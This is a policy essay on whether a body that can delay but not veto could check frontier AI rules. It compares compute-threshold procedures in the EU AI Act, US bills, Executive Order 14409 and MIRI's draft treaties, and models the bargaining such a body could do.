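# Whether a body that can delay but not veto could check rules on frontier AI

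## What is a power to delay, and which frontier AI rules could it act on?

A delaying power is the power to hold up a rule for a limited time but not to block it permanently. Constitutional lawyers call it a suspensive veto, and kings, presidents and upper houses of parliament have held versions of it since at least the eighteenth century. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the work companies do to train and release them. Several governments now make rules for frontier AI, including training rules, which govern how a company may build a model, and release rules, which govern when and how it may offer the finished model to anyone else. An institution that could delay such rules might catch mistakes that a hurried regulator would miss, but it might also just give companies more time without the rules.

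Suppose a national regulator requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release if its training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computation. The regulator finds that newer models become dangerous with less computation, so it lowers this compute threshold to 10²⁵. A developer with a finished model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which was previously exempt, would now have to test it before release. A second body, say a council of scientists and retired judges, thinks the regulator acted too quickly. The council can't strike down or amend the new threshold, but it can delay it for three months. The developer could then legally release its model untested in the tenth week. By the fourteenth week, the lower threshold applies even if the council still objects.

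The council's power is weaker than a veto in the everyday sense, and the difference is who can override it. Nobody can override an absolute veto, such as the one each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has over substantive resolutions. Overriding a qualified veto takes a larger majority than passing the rule. California Governor Gavin Newsom used a qualified veto in September 2024 against S.B. 1047, a state bill on frontier AI safety. Two-thirds of each house could have overridden him but did not. A lighter bill by the same senator, S.B. 53, became law a year later, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. A suspensive veto lasts only until the rule-maker reaffirms the rule by an ordinary majority or a set time passes. The standard modern example is the UK House of Lords, which can delay most bills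 for about a year.

These labels describe the law on paper, but a long enough delay can make a suspensive veto absolute in practice. The French constitution of 1791 gave Louis XVI a suspensive veto. He could refuse a decree, but it became law anyway if the next two legislatures passed it again in the same terms. Each legislature sat for two years, and the monarchy fell in 1792, before any of his refusals could be overridden. His veto was therefore in effect absolute while the constitution lasted.

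### The four parts of a delaying power

The practical effect of a power to delay depends on what triggers the delay, how long it lasts, what law applies in the meantime, and what happens when it ends.

In the opening case, the council decides whether to delay a rule. The alternative is a standstill, a waiting period that applies to every new rule while others examine it. Nobody has to object to start a standstill, but it also delays rules that nobody opposes.

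A delay may be fixed or renewable, and one that its holder can renew without limit amounts to a veto. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of Congress published in June 2026. It would have imposed a three-year override of state laws on how companies build AI models, which Congress could have renewed. Renewal could have made this temporary hold on state rules indefinite. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, objected to a three-year bar even without renewal, telling a panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

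During the delay, the old law usually still applies, as the old threshold does in the example. But a legislature could instead make the new threshold binding provisionally while the council examines it, so that developers would follow the stricter rule during the delay rather than the laxer one.

When the delay ends, the rule may take effect automatically, or the rule-maker may have to adopt it again, which gives opponents a second chance to defeat it. What the delay means for the developer who released a model in week ten depends on the rule's transitional provisions. If the lower threshold covers only releases after its effective date, that model never has to pass the test, so the three-month delay has permanently exempted it. If the rule also covers models already on the market, the delay has only postponed the test.

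EU law already contains something close to the opening case. The AI Act puts extra duties on the most capable general-purpose AI models, and it presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than a set amount of computation (10²⁵ FLOP in the Act as adopted in 2024). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change this threshold by a delegated act, which is a rule it makes under powers that the EU's legislators delegate to it. Under *Article 97 exercise of the delegation*, the Commission must notify such an act to the European Parliament and to the Council, where the member governments sit. The act enters into force only if neither objects within three months. Either can extend this period by three months, and both together can end it early by telling the Commission that they will not object.

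So notification starts the wait automatically, the wait lasts three or six months, and the old threshold applies in the meantime. The process differs from the council's in how it ends, because an objection from either Parliament or the Council stops the act permanently. The Commission could draft another one, but neither institution ever has to give way, so each holds an absolute veto preceded by a waiting period. Either can also revoke the delegated power altogether, according to the European Commission's *Article 97*, a summary on its website.

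This arrangement does, however, include a pure delaying power. If Parliament disliked the timing of a new threshold but not its substance, it could extend the period by three months and then let it run out without objecting. The paragraph on extensions does not require Parliament to give reasons. For those three months, Parliament would be acting just as the council does in the example.

The US House of Representatives' pending *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the compute threshold above which a model counts as a frontier model. The bill sets that threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A change could take effect no earlier than 180 days after its publication in final form. The public could comment before that publication, under the ordinary procedure for federal regulations. The provision gives no second institution the task of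 examining the change during the 180 days or the power to extend them, so the delay would do little more than give notice.

### Delaying a rule and delaying a model

In debates about AI, "delay" more often refers to delaying a model than delaying a rule, and the two are easily confused. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026) recounts that the company restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after it had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. In the same weeks, OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Both episodes delayed particular models, and neither delayed a rule.

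Two bills now before Congress would write such powers into law. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a covered system after an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The 30-day US review of models before release is similar because it also applies to one model at a time.

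These orders have time limits, so in a loose sense they are delaying powers. But they affect a developer in the opposite way from the council in the opening case. The orders put a hold on a model, which keeps the company back, while the council puts a hold on a new testing duty, which lets the company go ahead. A "delaying body" may therefore disappoint someone who wants AI development to slow down, because it mostly delays the rules they were hoping for.

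The two powers also call for different evidence. An official has to justify stopping one model with evidence about that model, such as a successful attack on its safeguards or a test result. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would bear the burden of defending the order, and could then go to court. The council would have to justify delaying a threshold with evidence about a whole class of models, including ones that nobody has trained yet. It might argue that the regulator's estimate of the danger rests on too few models, or that the new threshold will cover dozens of harmless ones. Because the dispute would not be about one developer's product, there may be no single party with both the interest and the knowledge to answer.

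A power to delay rules can affect a power to stop models, because the power to stop models itself comes from a rule. A delaying body could hold up the regulation that defines which models an emergency order may cover, and until the delay ended officials would have only the powers they already had. The body could not delay an order issued under a regulation already in force. From here on, "delaying power" always means a power over rules.

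### Tightening rules and loosening rules

So far the delayed rule has been a tightening rule, one that adds a restriction, and delaying it leaves developers free to do for three months what the rule would forbid. The council could also delay a loosening rule. For example, the regulator might decide that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers too many harmless models and raise it to 10²⁶. If the council thinks the regulator has given in to lobbying, it can delay the change for three months. The developer with a model at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP must then keep testing while the council makes its case. In both examples the same power keeps the existing law in force, so whether a delay helps safety depends on what that law is.

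Delaying a rule that loosens regulation also has drawbacks, and they are greatest when the rule is meant to head off a deadline. Europe had such a rule in the summer of 2026, though for a different kind of AI. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, were due to come under new duties on 2 August. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices and toys, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. If a delaying body had held the Omnibus for three months from 27 July, the duties would have started on schedule, applied for about twelve weeks, and then lapsed for more than a year. Supporters of the duties might say the delay had kept a safeguard in place. But a company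 that had to build a compliance system for twelve weeks' use could fairly complain, and so, probably, could the authorities who had to supervise it.

The Omnibus is also hard to classify as a whole. The same regulation banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material, and it widened the powers of the EU's AI Office. A body allowed to delay only changes that loosen rules would have had to split the text or decide which way it leaned overall. Any design that treats tightening and loosening differently will face this problem, because legislators trade a concession in one article for a restriction in another.

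The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, treats tightening and loosening differently, almost by accident. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it frees developers who fall below the new line from their duties, so the 180-day wait could only delay a loosening rule, and those developers would keep their duties during the wait. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the one-way power a weakness of the bill. He argues that if better algorithms let a company reach the same capabilities with less computation, a threshold that can only rise will miss dangerous models, and that Congress should let the Under Secretary move it in either direction.

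His argument is good, but the waiting period does no harm to safety only while the threshold can only go up. If Congress made the threshold adjustable both ways and left the 180-day clause as it stands, the clause would delay reductions too, and that would do some harm. An official who discovered that models at 5 × 10²⁵ operations had become dangerous could lower the threshold, but for six months companies could still release such models outside the regime. The same subsection applies each change only to obligations that arise on or after its effective date, so some of those models might never be subject to the duties that fall due at release.

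A power to delay that applies equally to all new rules still favors either caution or speed, depending on the rules already in force and who makes them. It tends to preserve strict duties where the law already imposes them. Where the law imposes few such duties, most new rules will add to them, so the delay will mainly prolong developers' freedom.

### Who makes frontier AI rules in late 2026

The EU has the fullest set of frontier AI rules. Its AI Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from the providers of these models, run its own evaluations, require corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's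 *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including help with biological or chemical weapons and loss of control over the model. A delay could therefore preserve a good deal of existing law if Brussels moved to loosen it, which is a realistic prospect.

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI, and the executive has acted through orders instead. Executive Order 14,409, of June 2026, invites companies to give the government access to their models before release, but does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. Perez points out that it supplied no legal basis for the directive against Anthropic a week later, which the government never published. An earlier order, of December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws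 in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it calls "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A delaying body would find it hard to act on measures like these, because a president can sign an order without formally notifying a second institution, and a directive to one company may achieve its purpose within hours.

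The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026, would set federal rules for frontier AI developers if it passes. Developers would have to publish information about each frontier model and report serious safety incidents. Larger developers would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and the very largest would have to submit to continuing assessment by licensed outside organisations. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, but the Democrats won both houses of Congress in that month's elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December, citing Politico, that Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte.

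The July text would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's main change, in the outline she released on 19 November, would let state laws stand where they protect more than the federal one. She had not published the full text by the end of November. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. If some version becomes law, the Under Secretary's regulations under it would be the most natural federal target for a delaying power, because they would have a draft, a comment period and an effective date.

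For now, the binding American rules made specifically for frontier developers come from the states. California enacted S.B. 53 in September 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026. CSIS found that all three require a developer to write and publish a safety framework, assess its models for dangerous capabilities and take steps against the worst outcomes. Illinois also requires outside audits, which the other two leave optional. Perez observes that state AI laws require reporting, assessment and disclosure but don't give anyone the power to stop a model. Many of the decisions that matter now are about how to carry out the laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California officials are still working out which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how to sort incoming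 incident reports. A delaying body in Sacramento would have more to act on in those decisions than in the next bill.

There is very little between states for such a body to delay. Treaties on the training or release of frontier models exist only as drafts. The best-known accord, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, is voluntary, and its twenty signatories are companies. CSIS counts it among the lightest-touch of the nine frameworks it compared. A company can adopt or drop such a commitment at any time, so another body could delay the change only if the companies first agreed to give notice and wait.

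## Has anyone proposed a delay-only body for frontier AI rules?

There appears to be no published proposal for a body that could delay rules on frontier AI but not veto them, though one may exist in a working paper or a consultation response. The idea is easier to find outside AI. The political theorist Kristian Skagen Ekeli, for instance, has proposed letting a minority of legislators delay a bill that they think will seriously harm future generations.

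Several AI policy designs include a waiting period for review. Two are draft treaties that would ban building superintelligence, and no government backs either. Two others, the EU's procedure for changing its compute threshold and a US executive order on testing new models, are already law or policy. These checks on AI rules or models often include a power to refuse as well as to delay.

### MIRI's draft agreement

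The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Its researchers expect human extinction if companies build such a system with anything like today's methods. In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a full draft treaty to prevent this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. It concedes that the political will does not yet exist.

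The draft limits training by the amount of computation. Anyone could carry out a run below 10²² FLOP without asking. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need a report and written approval, and a run above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Post-training, which is further training of an existing model, has a stricter ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed maximum. MIRI's *Summary*, a short, plain version of the agreement, cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Nobody could lawfully train a new model at today's frontier, so the reviewers would spend their time on much smaller ones.

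The limits would also have to be lowered over time. According to the research that Scher and colleagues rely on, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP next year could produce a model that would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, so a fixed limit would become laxer every month. The draft restricts research on AI algorithms partly to slow this down. It also sets up a Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General with a four-year term, that can change the thresholds.

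An Executive Council sits above the technical body, and its first members are the United States and China. Article III gives each of them a veto over anything the technical body decides, with no deadline for using it and no way to override it. Either country could use its veto just to delay a change. For example, China could veto a lower threshold in March because its companies weren't ready, then accept the same change in June, but nothing would oblige it to ever accept the change.

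The draft has a separate procedure for emergencies. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Suppose the technical body tests a model lawfully trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP and finds that it can do much of an AI researcher's job, so the Director-General cuts the limit from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³. Every developer in the coalition must obey the new limit that day, but either the United States or China can bring back the old one after thirty days by withholding approval.

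This is a provisional rule, one that takes effect immediately and expires unless another body confirms it. It is close to the reverse of a delaying power. A council that could only delay the new limit would leave the old one in force while it deliberated, and the new limit would then take effect even if the council opposed it or couldn't agree. In MIRI's draft, developers stop while the Executive Council deliberates, and the Director-General's new limit lapses if the Council rejects it or deadlocks.

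It is less clear whether one government could cut the thirty days short. The emergency clause provides that such changes "remain in effect for thirty days", which suggests that it couldn't. But the general veto in the same article covers all decisions by the technical body, and a government that opposed the new limit would surely cite it. If no single government can cut the period short, the Director-General has a thirty-day power that neither superpower can stop, and the rule-maker holds the closest thing in the draft to a suspensive power. Article III also leaves unclear whether the Director-General could issue the same change again on day 31. If so, repeated renewals could keep a limit in force that the Council had never approved.

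Scher and colleagues want careful review partly because "overzealous actors" might impose misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. A delaying body could address that worry, but they chose a veto instead. Part of the reason is probably diplomatic, since they expect powerful states to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. A state with a veto never has to live for more than a month under a limit it opposes, while a state that could only delay the limit would have to accept it once the delay ended.

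They also present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules. It would give that protection, because Washington could not raise the thresholds over Beijing's objection. But either government could also block a reduction, and if algorithms keep improving, leaving a threshold unchanged loosens the limit in effect. The veto therefore protects the existing thresholds even when lowering them would be safer.

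Article XIV applies the same principle to the treaty itself. The technical body may change definitions and methods, subject to the veto, but fundamental changes need an amendment that every Council member accepts. Other countries may suggest amendments, but the Council may ignore them. If France or India joined without a Council seat, it could not veto or delay a new threshold, though it would be invited to a review conference every three years.

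The draft treats individual training runs more strictly than it treats rules. Before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes, and the draft sets no deadline for their decision. Once training starts, the technical body can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. An order pausing a class of runs is hard to distinguish from a new rule, and it would have no expiry date.

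One part of the draft does impose a delay without allowing a veto. A country may leave the agreement after giving twelve months' notice, and the other members can't forbid it. But it would lose most of its reasons for leaving, because it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that year, and the others could still sabotage or bomb its AI facilities afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence.

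### The treaty draft from the book

A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It uses the same three thresholds and the same thirty-day emergency rule, and its drafters warn that they are not experts in international law. The two texts are worded similarly, and most of their differences concern who can block a decision.

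The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a Council of fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the other ten seats would rotate. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. When asked to approve an emergency change, the Council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those present and voting. Eight members could keep a lower threshold in force against American or Chinese opposition if all fifteen voted, and six could if only the minimum quorum of ten did.

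So an emergency limit is more likely to stay in force here than under MIRI's agreement, where one objection ends it. That also gives a great power less reason to join. Neither version creates a delaying body, because in both the Council can permanently end the new limit by declining to confirm it.

The more interesting difference is how the agency would handle training runs. A country must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it begins. Under *Article IV*, the run counts as approved if the agency has not replied after thirty days. A university laboratory whose government reported a run on 1 June could therefore start in July without a reply. Under MIRI's agreement, the laboratory would have to keep waiting, because it needs two signatures.

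Automatic approval puts the burden of acting on the reviewer, as a delay-only design would. But the agency can easily avoid this burden, because it can extend the thirty days as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. A government can appeal against "excessive" delay to the agency's Director or the Council, but the article doesn't define excessive, and the laboratory has no right of appeal. The agency can also deny a run if it doesn't get enough access to the data, and pause one that shows worrying results. It could therefore stop the laboratory either openly or by repeatedly extending the review.

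The treaty's amendment rule also treats silence as consent. An amendment recommended by the Council passes unless a member state, however small, rejects it within ninety days. The article offers no extension, so a state that only wanted more time to study the amendment would have to reject it outright. Oddly, a government with a mild objection has no gentler way to object than one with a fundamental objection.

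### The EU's objection period

The EU already has a waiting period for changes to a frontier AI threshold. Parliament or the Council of member governments has three to six months to object to the delegated act making the change, and an objection from either blocks it. The European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces the text of the AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, when the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP.

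Article 51 requires the Commission to amend that number when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but sets no deadline. The Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts the change, so governments will usually see the proposal before their three months begin.

Under the EU treaty article on delegated acts, published on EUR-Lex, Parliament can object to an act only by a majority of all its members, and the Council only by a qualified majority, which weights votes partly by population. Parliament has 720 seats, so 361 members must vote to object, and anyone who abstains or is absent in effect helps the Commission. The article requires these majorities for objecting to an act and for revoking the Commission's power, but it doesn't mention extending the time to object. An extension may therefore be easier to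 get than an objection, depending on each institution's internal rules, and members who couldn't find 361 votes against a new threshold might still be able to delay it until month six.

The wait is less worrying than it would be if the threshold alone decided which models fall in the most heavily regulated class. Exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs there. The Commission can also add a model by a separate decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the class. The three-month wait applies to delegated acts, not to these decisions. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP and Parliament extended the wait to six months, a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would fall below the old threshold throughout that time, but the Commission could still designate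 it individually.

This removes part of the usual objection to a delaying body, because a hold on a general rule does less damage if officials can deal with the worst cases one at a time while they wait. But designation takes more work than a threshold that catches models automatically, since someone in Brussels has to notice each model and build a case against it. That may be slow if dozens of models arrive in the same half-year.

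Parliament and the Council can revoke the Commission's power or oppose its renewal when the present five-year term ends in the summer of 2029. Either step would block good updates as well as bad ones. According to the European Commission, revocation doesn't affect acts already in force, so the existing number would stay and only new legislation could change it.

So far, the Commission itself has caused the delay. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update this threshold, which dates from 2023, but it had not committed to doing so. They presumably wanted it raised so that it would again pick out only the leading models. Parliament's three months can't begin until the Commission adopts a change, so a body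 that can only delay rules can't help when the regulator hasn't acted.

The EU treaty also makes it harder to turn this system into a delay-only one. It lists two conditions that a law may attach when it delegates power to the Commission: that the delegation can be revoked, and that a delegated act takes effect only if nobody objects. The list does not include a power to postpone a delegated act and then let it through. A legislator who wanted that power would have to argue that the list is open-ended, or keep the right to object and promise not to use it.

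### Executive Order 14409 and its thirty days

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, comes closest of the designs considered here to giving reviewers time without a right to refuse, at least on paper. The reviewers get that time to examine models, and the rule the order applies to those models is secret.

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies had sixty days to work out a voluntary framework with developers. A developer would first ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency would decide after consulting other officials, based on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer could give the government access to it for up to thirty days before releasing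 it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The thirty days therefore come before the partners' access, not directly before public release. A developer might give the government a model on 1 September, give it to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October, and open it to the public some weeks later. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and public release, and it does not provide for a verdict at the end of the thirty days. Officials who found something alarming could warn the developer and suggest giving the model to fewer partners at first, but the order gives them no power to stop the release.

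The window was controversial before anyone used it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had been due to sign on 21 May. He rejected that draft hours before the ceremony, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The final order set the window at 30 days, after negotiators reportedly discussed 90 and 14. BGR expected some people to dislike even 30 days but thought a voluntary framework was a workable start. A compulsory hold of any length would presumably face more resistance than this month of voluntary access did.

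The order's bar on mandatory licensing only prevents officials from citing the section on frontier models as authority for a compulsory licence, clearance or permit. It does not affect their powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. The thirty-day limit is also weak, because the order creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government. A developer whose model was still with the agencies on day 45 could withdraw from the arrangement, but it could not sue under the order to enforce the limit.

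Lawyers noticed early that the system might not feel voluntary to companies. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but points to the institutions it builds, including classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. A company that sells to federal agencies, or expects to need their goodwill, may not feel free to decline. By August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) was complaining that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

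ARI was arguing for a federal law with minimum standards for developers' safety plans, so it had reason to put the point sharply, and it didn't distinguish the order's reviews from other forms of pressure. But if ARI is even partly right, the reviewers can in practice refuse a release, a power the order doesn't give them. The secrecy makes this hard to check. When officials hold a model for three weeks and the developer then postpones its launch, an outsider can't tell whether the model failed a test, the developer found a fault itself, or someone in the White House pressed for the delay.

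There are decent reasons to classify some of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack, and a published test of hacking ability could tell attackers which weaknesses the NSA cares about. Developers might also train their models to score well on it. Neither reason obviously justifies classifying the threshold above which a model counts as dangerous, or the procedure for disputing a result. Governments could publish both and keep the test questions secret.

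The secrecy would make a delaying body almost useless. The threshold that makes a model "covered" is in practice a rule, because it determines which companies the government will expect to hand over their models. The NSA Director can apparently change it without public notice, a comment period or an effective date. A council can't object to a change it doesn't know about, so its members would need security clearances, and a statute would have to require the NSA to notify them, before they could use a power to delay changes to the threshold.

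### What no design provides

The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for three years without requiring anyone to examine them, and Congress could have overridden them permanently instead. Lawsuits can also delay state laws, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department has joined xAI's case against a Colorado statute on algorithmic discrimination. But a court that can suspend a law during a case can usually strike it down at the end.

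The table compares these designs. Its last column shows what happens if the reviewer does nothing, which is where a delaying power and a veto differ most.

| Design | What waits | Who reviews it | How long | Can the reviewer refuse? | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: ordinary threshold change | No fixed wait | US and China on the Council | No deadline | Yes, either one alone | The change stands |
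| Scher and colleagues: emergency threshold change | Nothing; the change binds at once | US and China on the Council | 30 days | Yes, either one alone | The change lapses |
| Scher and colleagues: run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The training run | US and Chinese inspectors | No deadline | Yes, either one alone | The run cannot start |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: emergency threshold change | Nothing; the change binds at once | Fifteen-member Council | 30 days | Yes, if no majority approves | The change lapses |
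| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The training run | International agency | 30 days, extendable without limit | Yes | The run may start |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: amendment that the Council recommends | The amendment | Every member state | 90 days | Yes, any state alone | The amendment passes |
| EU AI Act: threshold change | The new threshold | Parliament and Council | 3 months, or 6 | Yes, either one alone | The threshold takes effect |
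| Executive Order 14409 | Release to trusted partners, if the developer agrees | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days | Not under the order | The release goes ahead |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | State laws on building AI models | No reviewer | 3 years, renewable | Congress could preempt outright | State laws apply again, unless Congress renews |

Every reviewer of a rule in this table can also block it permanently. The only reviewers without a formal right to refuse are the agencies under Executive Order 14409, and they examine models rather than rules. The table has no body outside the rule-maker that could delay a new threshold for a fixed time, explain its objection, and then have to let the threshold through.

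The absence may have a fairly simple explanation. People who worry most about a bad rule want someone to be able to stop it, and they see a delay as a half-measure. Those more worried about a late rule want it to apply first and face review afterwards, which is why both treaty drafts have provisional emergency limits. Scher and colleagues think that a threshold set too high could end in extinction, while one set too low would mostly cost money and cause inconvenience. Anyone who accepts that comparison will see little reason to let a council postpone a lower limit, even for a month. The case for a delaying body has to come from someone who takes both kinds of mistake seriously and doubts that the regulator can tell them apart at the first attempt.

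Such a body could be a modest addition to some of these designs. In MIRI's draft agreement, for example, a third of the countries without Council seats could be allowed to suspend a non-emergency change for sixty days. They would get a hearing they don't have under the current draft, and neither superpower would have to give up its veto. The Director-General could still use the emergency procedure to change an urgent threshold the same day, without the sixty-day delay.

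## How can a body that cannot refuse a rule still change it?

A country that could suspend a new threshold for sixty days, but never refuse it, would still have some influence over the final number. It could offer to end the suspension early in return for a change, or use the time to look for mistakes in the rule or campaign against it in public. If the rule-maker has its own deadline, sixty days might be enough to make it miss that deadline. Only the search for mistakes depends on the country being right about the rule.

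### Bargaining

A rule-maker in a hurry will give something up to avoid a delay. The best-known account of this comes from research on parliaments with two chambers, because many upper houses can delay a bill but not defeat it. *A model of intercameral bargaining*, a chapter in George Tsebelis and Jeannette Money's book *Bicameralism* (1997), treats the two houses as players dividing a dollar, a game taken from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. The players take turns proposing a split, and the dollar is worth less to both of them after each round without agreement. Suppose a dollar received one round later is worth 80 cents to the lower house and 90 cents to the upper house. If the lower house makes the first offer, it gets about 36 cents in Rubinstein's solution, and the more patient upper house gets about 64.

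A later chapter, *The process of intercameral bargaining*, gives three reasons why a house might be impatient. Its members may want to look efficient, have a fiscal or political crisis to resolve, or fear that supporters will desert the bill.

Tsebelis and Money tested their theory on France, where the government can end a dispute over an ordinary bill by asking the National Assembly, the lower house, to decide alone. The Senate can therefore delay such a bill but not stop it. It still won many concessions on a 1974 reform of state broadcasting that took only ten days to pass, according to *Bicameral Negotiations* (1995), an earlier article by the same pair. It failed to get what it wanted on a 1973 bill about commerce and crafts. So an upper house can sometimes win many concessions without delaying a bill for long, presumably because the government badly wants the bill passed.

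A short calculation, which is the author's own and not Tsebelis and Money's, gives a sense of how much a delay might be worth. Suppose a rule is worth V to the rule-maker if it takes effect today. Let d be the yearly discount factor, the share of that value left after a year's wait. After T years the rule is worth dᵀV. The rule-maker could instead weaken the rule, lose an amount c, and have V − c at once. It will prefer the weaker rule as long as V − c is at least dᵀV, so the most it will concede is:

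**(1 − dᵀ)V**

If V is 100, T is one year and d is 0.9, the rule-maker will concede up to 10.

The rule-maker might also lose power during the delay, and its successor might drop the rule, as a new US administration did in 2025 with a rule on exports of AI chips. If the chance of this is q, waiting is worth only (1 − q)dᵀV, and the largest concession rises to:

**[1 − (1 − q)dᵀ]V**

If q is 0.3 and the other numbers stay the same, waiting is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63, so the rule-maker will concede up to 37. A regulator that wants a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might settle for 2 × 10²⁵ to avoid losing 10, and for 5 × 10²⁵ to avoid losing 37. The higher threshold would exempt the developer in the opening example, whose model took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

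The regulator could concede a later start date instead of changing the rule's content. Fagan's *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* discusses "sunrise" rules, which start some time after they pass. Daniel Herz-Roiphe and David Singh Grewal had suggested that legislators who would reject a difficult reform today might accept one that begins later. The regulator could likewise keep its threshold at 10²⁵ and offer to start the rule two months late. A council that could have imposed a three-month delay might accept that offer.

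### When a delay works as a veto

The table gives the largest concession, out of 100, for delays of different lengths when d is 0.9.

| Length of delay | No risk that the rule dies | 30% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 32 | 90 |
| 1 year | 10 | 37 | 91 |
| 5 years | 41 | 59 | 94 |

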